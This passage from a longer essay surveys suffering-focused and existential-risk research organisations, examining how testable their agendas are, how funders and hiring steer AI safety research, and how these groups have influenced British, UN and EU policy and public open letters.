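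The same test applies to CLR's own projects. Almost everyone would prefer an AI without malice, so work on malicious personas does well on outcome. It does less well on implementation, because some of the remedies require developers to train malicious components. Safe Pareto improvements are designed to do well on outcome, but CLR can't be sure that AIs will adopt them.

The distinction is useful as a checklist, but it is not a finding. The Center on Long-Term Risk has published nothing else on prioritisation or macrostrategy since the start of 2025, and strategic readiness isn't one of the two agendas that now cover most of its work. DiGiovanni has suggested a study that could produce a testable result. Researchers would compare forecasting methods across subjects that differ in how often new discoveries have overturned people's views, and see which methods perform best as surprises become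 more frequent.

### Building capacity and improving institutions

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) responds to uncertainty by looking for work that should help in many different futures. It also favours building capacity, which means gaining the knowledge, people and money to act well later. Its research covers suffering-focused ethics, the strategic situation and the search for promising interventions.

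Vinding argues that ignorance is a reason for capacity-building. If important considerations remain undiscovered, it is valuable to be able to act on them once they are found. DiGiovanni objects that any actual project, such as training more researchers, also has side effects that could influence which values or institutions become permanent. Those effects might well outweigh the intended benefit. Vinding accepts that they may be large, but thinks they weaken rather than eliminate the case for a project.

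This is the main practical disagreement between the two groups' researchers, and no experiment now available could settle it. CRS could at least measure whether its courses lead people to do useful research. A positive result would show that CRS had built capacity, but not that the capacity will reduce suffering.

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) also argues for working on institutions, because laws, markets and research norms shape people's incentives and affect which problems get lasting attention. Better institutions could reduce several of the risk factors for s-risks at once. CRS wants this work to be nonpartisan, since a cause tied to one political side attracts a backlash and loses potential allies. The case is easiest to accept for institutions that help people notice and correct mistakes, since making a government more effective in general could also make it more effective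 at cruelty.

### Malevolent leaders

In 2020 David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued for reducing the influence of people with strongly psychopathic, narcissistic or sadistic traits, because advanced technology could make such people far more dangerous as leaders. One of their proposals was to develop hard-to-cheat tests for these traits and use them to screen candidates for very powerful positions.

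Keeping sadists out of power would be a good outcome by most standards, since hardly anyone wants one in charge. But screening for them is difficult, because a ruler could use the test to disqualify honest rivals, and the people most worth screening are often those best able to avoid it.

Researchers could test this proposal by checking whether scores predict later cruelty or abuse of power. CLR has published no such study of people since the start of 2025. Its measured results on malevolence come from experiments on language models, in which researchers can create a malicious character and try to remove it. Those experiments provide little evidence about how to keep a dangerous person out of office.

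### Animals and digital minds

Some researchers hope to prevent future suffering through moral circle expansion, which means widening people's moral concern to include animals and digital minds. Baumann discussed it in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Tobias Baumann on Space Colonization and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). CRS has since published essays on how AI governance overlooks animals, whether AI welfare deserves serious attention and whether AI systems should have basic rights. CRS acknowledges that many people would show some concern for AI systems without granting rights to current or near-future ones.

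Another CRS essay suggests that making concern about suffering public could matter as much as spreading it. People who care about suffering may stay silent because they don't know that others care too.

Wider concern could also backfire. A society that valued digital minds might create far more of them, with a slightly wrong idea of what makes them happy. Extortionists might also threaten to harm digital minds to get what they want from that society. These possibilities make the long-run benefit of wider concern less certain, though they don't show that indifference would be safer.

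Psychologists can test part of the case with surveys and experiments that show who cares about digital minds and which arguments change people's attitudes. The Sentience Institute does this kind of research. Nobody has shown that a change in attitudes would last through the arrival of advanced AI or alter how a future economy treats digital minds.

### AI and space

In late 2026 CRS published a set of open questions on AI and space, which it expects to be especially important in its near-term work. It wants to know how developments in each area could increase or reduce severe suffering, and how anyone might intervene. It also launched an essay contest on space expansion. CRS holds that suffering matters equally whenever it occurs, and assumes that most sentient beings will live in the long-term future, many of them perhaps artificial.

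CRS has set out arguments for and against people who want to reduce suffering focusing on AI. The argument for is that AI might soon transform the world in a way that no ordinary tool could. If machines become more capable than people, clever humans would no longer be controlling simple tools. AI could also intensify conflict, strengthen harmful institutions or concentrate power, so work on AI might address many sources of suffering together.

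Sceptics see AI as one important cause among many, and worry that focusing on it would draw people away from more reliable ways of reducing suffering. Showing that the stakes are higher doesn't answer this objection. If the gains and losses to future generations in the donation example were ten times as large, the wish would be worth 51 and the nets anywhere from −690 to 60, so the donor still wouldn't know which was better. The case for prioritising AI therefore needs specific measures with predictable effects, such as a safeguard against a known fault in training.

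Space governance is harder to test than AI, because researchers can run experiments on today's models but not on a civilisation spread across many planets. They could study how earlier treaties shaped later behaviour, though a treaty that has lasted decades is weak evidence about one that must last millennia. CRS expects to develop more specific questions as it learns more. So far its work on AI and space has produced arguments and research questions but no testable result.

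## How funding and staffing steer the research

Nobody can observe whether a project has improved the far future, so donors and employers have to judge it by other means, and in doing so they largely determine what researchers work on. By one former grantmaker's estimate, only 30 to 60 people worldwide choose grants for AI safety, and they now hand out hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### How many people work on AI safety

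A 2025 estimate puts the wider field of AI safety at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400.

The institutes that started the field are now a small part of it. The estimate puts a combined 36 full-time-equivalent staff at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), MIRI, Forethought, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and Rethink Priorities, compared with 135 at government bodies in Britain, America and the European Union.

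The author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, looked at their websites, staff lists and publications, and guessed how many people at each one worked on safety. Readers soon pointed out both undercounts and overcounts. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 listed. A researcher at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 FTE thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The list leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who study safety without calling it that. It also includes the old Forethought Foundation, presumably in place of the newer Forethought.

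Part of the increase since 2022 comes from finding organisations that the first estimate missed. The field has clearly grown a great deal, but the data are too rough to show that it nearly tripled.

As of April 2026, nobody seems to have published a reliable count of people working in AI safety that year. Fellowship programmes expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as the field had employed a year earlier. If a third of them found jobs in AI safety, the field would grow by more than half. Many won't, because employers mostly want experienced researchers who need little supervision. The field is still small compared with the industry it studies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

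### Where the money comes from

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the largest funder for years. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports that by December 2021 it had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risk. Its spending on AI safety in 2023 was about $46 million, according to Longterm Wiki. In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building up the field. The categories may not match exactly, but the increase is far too large for that to explain it.

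For a few months in 2022 the field seemed to have a second very large funder, the FTX Future Fund, which drew its money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. The fund began making grants early that year. When the business collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of its promises.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each of the main funders gives. Manifund is itself a small funder that runs a public platform for grants. The table shows the bulletin's nine largest entries.

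| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
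| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Including four smaller funders brings the totals to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because some funders give through others, and not all of the money is for AI. Coefficient's $1 billion, for example, is for catastrophic risks in general. Even so, Coefficient supplied about 70% of the 2025 total and expected to supply over half in 2026.

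The funders are more varied than the donors behind them. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. In 2026 Moskovitz also joined Jaan Tallinn as a donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and gave $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. He was also due to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. A researcher whom Coefficient turns down can now apply to other evaluators, but the money may still come from Moskovitz. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters.

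FLI has depended on technology fortunes from the start. It began with $10 million from Elon Musk and later launched a $25 million AI safety programme with support from Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency. Its published list of grants for 2025 has eight entries worth $7.1 million, about a quarter of the total amount its accounts show for grants to other charities.

More money is coming from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and one of the company's co-founders runs the foundation's programme on AI resilience. By November 2026, the foundation hadn't published a list of the grants it had described in June. Astralis, by contrast, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

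Totals by cause are harder to find, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates them for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its author sorted 89 organisations by their recent work, put some in two categories, and took the midpoint between the lowest and highest possible total for each cause. AI received about $29.4 million, or 86%, and biosecurity about $2.6 million. All other global catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, received about $160,000, or 0.5%. The author has the impression that AI used to receive less than half of the fund's money, but had not analysed earlier years as closely.

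### How a donor's values reach a researcher

A funder can shape a field by choosing whom to pay, without telling anyone what to conclude. Coefficient finds most of its grantees through its own research rather than applications. Macroscopic doesn't answer most of the proposals it receives, and FLI doesn't accept unsolicited requests. Someone with an idea that none of these funders has thought of may never get it considered.

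Some donors also publish their priorities. Tallinn's include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. MIRI, which has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also wants an off-switch, though its leaders reached that view for their own reasons. But a donor who agrees with a group can help it grow much faster than its rivals.

Evaluators often come from the groups and networks that need the grants. The 15 people who advise Lightcone Commons include Yudkowsky and Soares, the leaders of MIRI. Such evaluators understand the research better than outsiders would, but they are likely to favour their own view of the problem. Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both use several evaluators, which should limit any one person's influence.

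Funders can also withdraw support because of what a grantee says. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly cancelled the rest of a grant to one researcher, saying the researcher's public statements were contrary to its values. The organisation that runs the fund's grant rounds doesn't want to recommend work likely to inflame public debate about AI. In 2026 it set up a panel of nine outside organisations to give opinions on disputed grants, though the panel can't approve or block them.

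In 2025, Coefficient closed its team for comparing catastrophic risks. The team's leader explained that specialists in each programme knew more about their own subjects, so the team had mostly ended up helping with their projects. Another team, which studied broader questions about worldviews, ended the same year after its members left. Coefficient's specialists can still compare causes, but few people there now do so as their main job. A programme officer for AI is less likely than a neutral researcher to conclude that the money should go to preventing nuclear war.

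Funders also pass on their values through hiring. One grantmaker in AI governance said that funders often do better to hire a young person who shares their values than an experienced outsider, because experience can come later. Fellowships, many of which accept fewer than 3% of applicants, have a similar effect because employers treat a place on one as evidence that a candidate cares about the mission. Selecting for shared values makes sense for a charity with an unusual aim, but it filters out people who would question that aim.

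Career advice influences the research at an even earlier stage. According to the forum entry *S-risk*, 80,000 Hours rated s-risks a "potential highest priority area" in 2022, meaning that closer study might move them to the top of its list. A student who wants the best-supported option will probably choose an area already at the top.

University teaching can have the same bias. Knutsson examined a model syllabus from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Its section on the far future listed seven texts, three of them by CEA trustees. One text was a neutral survey, but none defended a pessimistic view, although several philosophy professors had published such defences. The syllabus dates from 2019 or earlier, so it may not be typical of what students read now.

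### The 2019 guidelines on pessimism

In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), then CLR's parent organisation, agreed with Nick Beckstead, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, on how each side should write about the long-term future. Beckstead is a philosopher whose doctoral thesis argued that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important.

In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worried that someone might try to cause human extinction if they held three beliefs: (1) the future will probably contain more bad than good; (2) one should maximise expected value by one's own judgement, even against common sense and other people's wishes; and (3) one should take such ideas literally and act on them. EAF already argued against the second belief and considered the third central to effective altruism, so it asked writers to be careful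 about promoting the first.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) encouraged writers to focus on practical ways to reduce s-risks instead of how bad the future could be overall. It asked those who did discuss the deeper questions to present more of the case against their own position than academic norms require. It also asked writers to promote compromise and to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. EAF wanted people to follow this advice in everything from social media posts to scholarly papers, but to choose honesty if it conflicted with cooperation.

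In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked writers on these subjects to acknowledge that a surviving humanity might have a tragic future. They were also asked to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average, and to mention ways to prevent astronomical harm where this seemed helpful. The endorsers included 80,000 Hours, MIRI, Open Philanthropy, Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord.

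EAF expected joint retreats with leading AI researchers, better recruits and more access to large donors. In July 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded it $1 million over two years. Beckstead was one of two staff members who investigated the grant.

Knutsson, who was affiliated with EAF's research institute, objected to the guidelines and asked the institute to remove him from its website. He suspected that the grant was partly meant to silence pessimistic views. He reports being told, in effect, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines, and gathered from a manager that the grant might not have happened without them. Stefan Torges of EAF also asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper on the world destruction argument, which a journal had already accepted. He refused, and Torges let the matter drop. The guidelines suggested citing Beckstead's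 thesis and works by several of Beckstead's colleagues. Knutsson saw this as a way for Beckstead and these colleagues to promote their own ideas.

Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy and EAF whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. Open Philanthropy said it had nothing to add to its public grant page, and Torges declined to answer for EAF. Knutsson doesn't accuse EAF's staff of malice, and admits that he lacks conclusive evidence for some of what he suspects.

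*Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020* gives EAF's own account. EAF published both documents and conceded that it should have published them sooner and consulted people more systematically. It said the guidelines would make discussion more balanced and help ensure that anyone persuaded by its writings would also reject violence. It also expected them to bring "increased interest in s-risks by major funders", and mentioned the Open Philanthropy grant in the same sentence. EAF therefore connected the guidelines with the money, but this doesn't show that the grant was conditional on them.

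One reader thought the bargain required more of suffering-focused writers than of totalists. Totalists already have reasons to worry about terrible futures, so they can easily mention them, whereas EAF was asking suffering-focused writers to cite arguments against their own ethics. EAF replied that both documents recommended moral uncertainty and attention to the other side's concerns, and that balanced writing would persuade more people. The reader partly accepted this, but still thought the two sides were being asked to do different things.

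Asking an author to include the best counterarguments is good editing, but doing so through private documents is harder to defend, and an officer of a foundation that was considering a large grant wrote one of them. Academics had particular reason to be wary. The Global Priorities Institute, which isn't among the endorsers, had reservations, according to a message that Knutsson quotes.

CLR almost stopped publishing on ethics after 2018, but the guidelines don't fully explain this change. EAF had already decided to do less public moral advocacy after feedback from other effective altruists, which seems to have influenced it gradually before the grant. EAF says it considered practical research more pressing anyway. The ethical writing then continued at the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which has no large funder.

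### Whether one outlook dominates

Cremer and Kemp, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argue that the whole field depends too much on one moral outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". They say it combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism.

They examine the field's best-known texts and definitions. They object, for example, that Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of control over nature. Under this definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that kills everyone. They think most people would find it strange to group these two futures together.

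Cremer and Kemp use citation counts to show how influential the approach is. By May 2021, two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few papers with an alternative framework had 24. The comparison exaggerates the difference in influence, because Bostrom's papers date from 2002 and 2013 and had more time to be cited than the alternative, which dates from 2018. Their claim that the outlook is unrepresentative is easier to accept, because they cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism.

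An earlier version of *Democratising Risk* (2024) recommends studying how humanity might die out separately from the question of which future would be best, bringing in people with other views, and giving the public a say in decisions about risk. The published version also argues that the approach it criticises serves the interests of elites who themselves contribute to existential risk.

Some early readers replied that the field was already diverse, and that the techno-utopian approach either didn't exist or didn't dominate. The reply has some merit. The Global Priorities Institute published work disputing the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value, and Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument doesn't depend on benefits to future generations. One reader who welcomed Cremer and Kemp's paper was fully committed to studying existential risk but doubted the approach's moral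 and factual claims. Cremer and Kemp had anticipated part of the readers' reply by calling the approach an "ideal type", which few authors hold in full. But that makes their claim hard to test, because an author who rejects two of the three parts might still count as an example.

The reaction to "Democratising Risk", a paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, may be better evidence of a problem than the paper itself. Cremer and Kemp said that senior scholars had tried to stop them from publishing it, largely for fear of offending funders, and that they had lost friends and collaborators over it. They didn't know whether the fear was justified. William MacAskill replied that he was sorry they had needed to worry about funding, and offered to support detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Fear of losing money can narrow research even if no funder would punish a critic, because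 cautious people decide not to write some papers and nobody else notices that they are missing.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the field from outside in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), an ethnography. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they looked at online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found a close-knit community with its own jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and more influence on policy than its size would suggest. They warned of a monoculture, in which people who learn from the same sources make the same mistakes.

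*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of attempts to find faults in their work, so that outsiders could check their claims instead of taking them on trust. This would work well for an experiment on a language model, but much less well for a judgement that the future is worth more than the present, because there is nothing to replicate.

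Neither study measures what people in the field believe, and there seems to be no published survey of how many hold totalist or suffering-focused views. The best evidence on the suffering-focused side is a remark by Vollmer and colleagues, who knew most of the people concerned. They wrote that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect, on factual grounds, that the long-term future will be very good. If so, these researchers differ from totalists mainly in giving more weight to suffering, or in thinking that too few people work on s-risks.

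### Why the field moved towards AI

Ethics better explains why people began working on AI risk than why so many do so now. MIRI and FHI took up the subject because of arguments about the far future and about machines more intelligent than people, at a time when there were few jobs in it and no AI system was remotely dangerous. By the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT made the subject familiar to the public, Open Philanthropy had given $332 million for AI, biosecurity and other catastrophic risks, 59% of it for AI.

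Technical progress better explains the growth since then. In the 2025 estimate, the number of technical researchers starts to rise steeply around 2020, and policy work speeds up around 2023. Governments that had never endorsed longtermism set up their own AI safety institutes. The analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants also attributes the fund's shift towards AI to advances in the technology.

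CLR, a suffering-focused group, turned to experiments on language models while existential-risk funders were putting a growing share of their money into AI. If differences in ethics had driven these changes, the totalist and suffering-focused groups should have moved apart, so both seem to have been reacting to the same events. But they also share longtermism and several donors, and the comparison can't rule out that either of these influenced both groups.

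Money and jobs probably strengthened the shift towards AI. Many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees moved into AI in the year or two before the 2025 analysis. Some were probably responding to the technology itself and others to the availability of grants. The danger from nuclear war probably did not fall as sharply as its share of the fund's money, which suggests that AI drew resources away from other risks as well as attracting new resources. In August 2026 a Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made small grants since 2017.

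Ethical differences still affect which problems people study within AI. Macroscopic, whose founders include Jonas Vollmer and David Althaus, concentrates on misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. It planned to give up to $100 million in 2026 across all its interests, including animal welfare. Five per cent of that would more than double the combined budgets of CLR and CRS, so a shortage of money can't fully explain why so few people study s-risks. Two other factors may matter more: the shortage of suitable researchers and the judgement, even among sympathetic donors, that other work on AI is a better way to prevent suffering.

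## How the organisations influence policy

Existential-risk groups try to influence governments by advising officials, setting up policy institutes, helping researchers get public-sector jobs and campaigning. Suffering-focused groups talk mostly to AI companies and other researchers. Parliaments publish the evidence they receive and the groups report their own meetings, so it is fairly easy to show that officials consulted one of these groups. Showing that the advice changed a decision is much harder, because officials rarely name the source of an idea and often hear the same one from several people.

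### Ord's plan for extreme risks

In October 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the House of Lords appointed a committee to examine how Britain prepares for national emergencies. Ord, in *Three lines of defence*, sent the committee a plan based on common practice in industry:

1. Eight small units inside government departments would manage extreme risks from day to day. One would cover AI, for example, and another biological security.
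2. A new deputy national security adviser, with an office of civil servants, would check that the departments were doing this properly.
3. An independent National Extreme Risks Institute, with a staff of 13, would audit the whole system from outside government.

Ord put the cost at £8.26 million a year, about half of it for the adviser to spend on early reforms. Over a century, this would come to £826 million at constant prices. Covid-19 cost the British government an estimated £376 billion, so the plan would break even if it had about a one in 455 chance of preventing one such disaster in that century. This calculation leaves out future generations, though Ord also gave the committee the one-in-six estimate from *The Precipice*.

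Besides giving advice, Ord said that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million and that about 20 experts had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies. This could have helped the government to start quickly, but one small network would then have supplied the idea, some of the money and some of the staff for a system meant to provide independent scrutiny.

*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published by a UK Parliament committee in December 2021, recommended an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer. The committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses, according to CSIC, a Cambridge engineering centre whose founding head sat on the committee. The recommendation is close to Ord's second and third proposals combined, but in the paragraphs leading up to it, the committee credits other witnesses, including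 the former minister Oliver Letwin and the statistician David Spiegelhalter, and doesn't mention Ord.

Martin Rees, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave the field a more direct link to the inquiry. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), a minister praised the committee's report and credited Rees with fathering it, "or perhaps grandfathered" it. If the minister was right, the field may have done more to get Parliament to study the subject than to shape the committee's recommendations.

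In March 2022, the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* accepted many of the committee's recommendations, but described many of the improvements as "actions that we have identified separately". Ministers had already set up a cabinet subcommittee of the kind the Lords wanted. They promised only to think further about the independent office and the chief risk officer.

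A year later neither existed. James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that had argued for similar reforms, said so in evidence to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *UK Resilience* (2023). Ginns added that the government's new emergency plans also lacked the three lines of defence. Ginns had no reason to play down the think tank's success, so this is good evidence that the main proposals had so far failed.

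### From *Future Proof* to a biosecurity strategy

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience turns research on extreme risks into proposals that British officials can use. In June 2021 its staff published *Future Proof* with researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Cambridge. *Future Proof* argued that Britain should use the recovery from the pandemic to prepare for worse disasters, much as it had built new institutions after the Second World War (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021). FHI explained at the launch that the report rated the government's attention to each threat and costed its proposals in time for a review of public spending.

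Sandberg mentions that the Paymaster General, a government minister, referred favourably to the report in a speech. He also lists eight FHI staff whom the British Parliament invited to present their work. Both facts show that politicians were listening, but not that FHI changed any decision.

The refreshed Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 is a more promising case. It made one minister and one senior official responsible for biosecurity and gave an outside advisory board the job of auditing the work. Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, point out that *Future Proof* had recommended such an audit. They also welcome a council they had proposed in 2019, through which officials could consult scientists and industry. Before the strategy came out, the think tank and its Cambridge colleagues answered a public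 call for evidence and attended discussions with the officials writing it.

Rose and colleagues say that the strategy reflects their recommendations, which is a weaker claim than saying that the recommendations caused it. The government had promised to refresh the strategy before Rose and colleagues took part in these discussions, and the pandemic gave it an obvious reason to do so. The audit board is the most specific match, but auditors and banks have used the same three-line structure for years, so officials could have found the idea elsewhere. No official seems to have published an account that would settle whether the recommendations influenced the strategy.

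The strategy has had results, regardless of who deserves credit for it. The UK Government (2026) reported in July that a "Biothreats Radar" now supplied real-time data on biological incidents. It also reported that it had published a pandemic plan backed by around £1 billion and held the largest non-military national exercise in British history.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience says it has sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft risk assessments, with contributions from its AI and biosecurity teams, and has briefed Labour politicians on a three-line structure. In September 2025 it warned that ministers lacked the powers to intervene in an AI emergency and relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments, as the lawyer Tom Whittaker explains in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The warning is specific enough for Parliament to act on, and a future bill could be compared with it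 clause by clause.

### Future generations at the United Nations

In 2020 the members of the United Nations asked its secretary-general, António Guterres, to recommend ways to address the world's shared problems. Guterres's office consulted outside experts, including Ord. According to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, Ord stressed that "future generations" means more than today's young people, and that international institutions should start preparing for risks more severe than Covid-19.

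*Our Common Agenda*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres's report of September 2021, discussed existential risk and proposed a declaration on future generations. Governments adopted one at a UN summit in September 2024. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank that works with diplomats, took part in the discussions beforehand. The declaration commits governments to take account of people not yet born, but it isn't legally binding.

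Ord probably had some effect on the 2021 report, because the secretary-general's office sought his advice and the report covered his subject. The case for influence on the declaration is much weaker. Many governments negotiated its wording, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations in 1997, three years before the oldest existential-risk organisation began. No independent observer seems to have traced a clause to Ord or the Simon Institute.

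Ord's book *The Precipice* also reached the UN through the British prime minister, who, Sandberg notes, quoted it in a speech to the General Assembly. The speech was good publicity for the book, but it is not evidence that the prime minister adopted any of its recommendations.

### General-purpose AI in European law

The European Union's AI Act shows how lobbying and expert drafting can follow one another. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, regulated AI mainly by intended use, with strict rules for systems that select job applicants, for example. General-purpose models have no single intended use, so most of the duties would not have applied to the companies that built them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) urged legislators to close this gap.

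The final law, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". FLI had asked for something like this well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the problem obvious, which is a point in its favour. But legislators were still negotiating at that point and would have had to address general-purpose models anyway. FLI's early work may have made a solution easier to find, but showing that it changed the outcome would require examining the successive drafts and interviewing the negotiators.

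After the law passed, the EU's code of practice for models with systemic risk had to set out what companies should do to obey it. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside FHI, served as a vice-chair in the drafting, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). He had also contributed to *Future Proof*. A vice-chair helps to write the text rather than commenting on it, so this role is clearer evidence of influence than any consultation response, but it doesn't show which passages would have been different with another person in the post.

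### People who move into government and companies

Jade Leung's career shows how an institute can influence policy by training people who go on to work in government. Leung was on the team that launched FHI's AI governance programme in 2017 and co-wrote *Future Proof* in 2021. By November 2025 Leung was both the British prime minister's adviser on AI and the chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Both appointments are on the public record.

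GovAI tries to help more people into such careers. In 2025 about 18,000 people applied for around 80 places on its three-month fellowships. It also lent staff to Britain's technology department and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where two of them worked on strategic forecasting. Former fellows and visiting scholars have joined the AI Security Institute, the US Senate, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft. About 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship.

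That figure is weak evidence of how much difference the fellowship made. GovAI accepts fewer than one applicant in 200, and many fellows would probably have found influential jobs anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate. It is also unclear how far former fellows carry GovAI's priorities into new jobs, because there they answer to ministers or company managers.

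Former colleagues of GovAI's researchers often work on AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without further precautions. GovAI's researchers comment on drafts of these frameworks and also advise the officials who have to judge them, so they know both sides better than most outsiders do. The arrangement works only if the researchers are willing to tell officials that a company's plan is inadequate, even when former colleagues wrote it.

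Fellowships in the US Congress have caused the most controversy. In October 2023 the news site Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit funded largely by Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of AI specialists in congressional offices and government agencies. Critics quoted in the article feared that the fellows would push Congress to focus on speculative future dangers and to favour licensing rules that could protect the largest AI companies from competition.

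Horizon replied that it exists to bring technical expertise into government and doesn't tell fellows which policies to support. Its defenders could add that outside organisations have paid for scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s, because congressional offices have small budgets and few technical staff. This answers the complaint that the practice is improper in itself, but the worry about who selects the fellows remains. However, knowing who paid a fellow's salary doesn't show that the fellow changed a bill.

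### Open letters and elections

Some researchers want to halt AI development or strictly limit it, which is more than a sympathetic official can deliver. FLI and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, have therefore appealed to the public with short statements signed by well-known people.

| Date | Organiser | Main message | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Companies should pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No leading company paused |
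| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | The president of the European Commission quoted it to the European Parliament |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support | The leading companies went on building more capable systems |
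| November 2026 | Center for AI Safety | Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" | Too early to tell |

The pause letter did not bring about the pause it called for, and Elon Musk, one of its best-known signatories, launched a new AI company within months. It did make the idea of a pause familiar to journalists and politicians, though such a change is hard to measure or to attribute to one letter.

The statement of May 2023 was easy to sign because it was a single sentence that asked for nothing specific. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters polled for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, agreed with the statement's wording.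 The next year, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same wording.

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, read this statement out in September 2023, which is independent evidence that it reached people in power. In November Britain held the first international summit on AI safety and announced the institute where Leung now works. The statement may have contributed to these decisions, but nobody can say how much, because ChatGPT and its successors had already alarmed governments. Agreement in a poll is also weak evidence of political pressure, since voters give up nothing by agreeing.

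By November 2026 the Center for AI Safety was criticising Anthropic, whose head had signed the center's earlier statement. Its newsletter, *AISN #86* (November 2026), reported that a new statement had gained over 1,000 signatures within a week. The organisers objected partly to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The new statement has a clear target, so its effect should be easier to observe. Anthropic could restore the commitments, or investors could ask about them before its shares go on sale.

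Some safety campaigners also took part in the US midterm elections that month. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and those backed by the AI industry did poorly, but judged that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a group whose candidates won can't assume that its support elected them. A better test of these groups' influence will be whether the new Congress passes a law they asked for, which would still need the president's signature.

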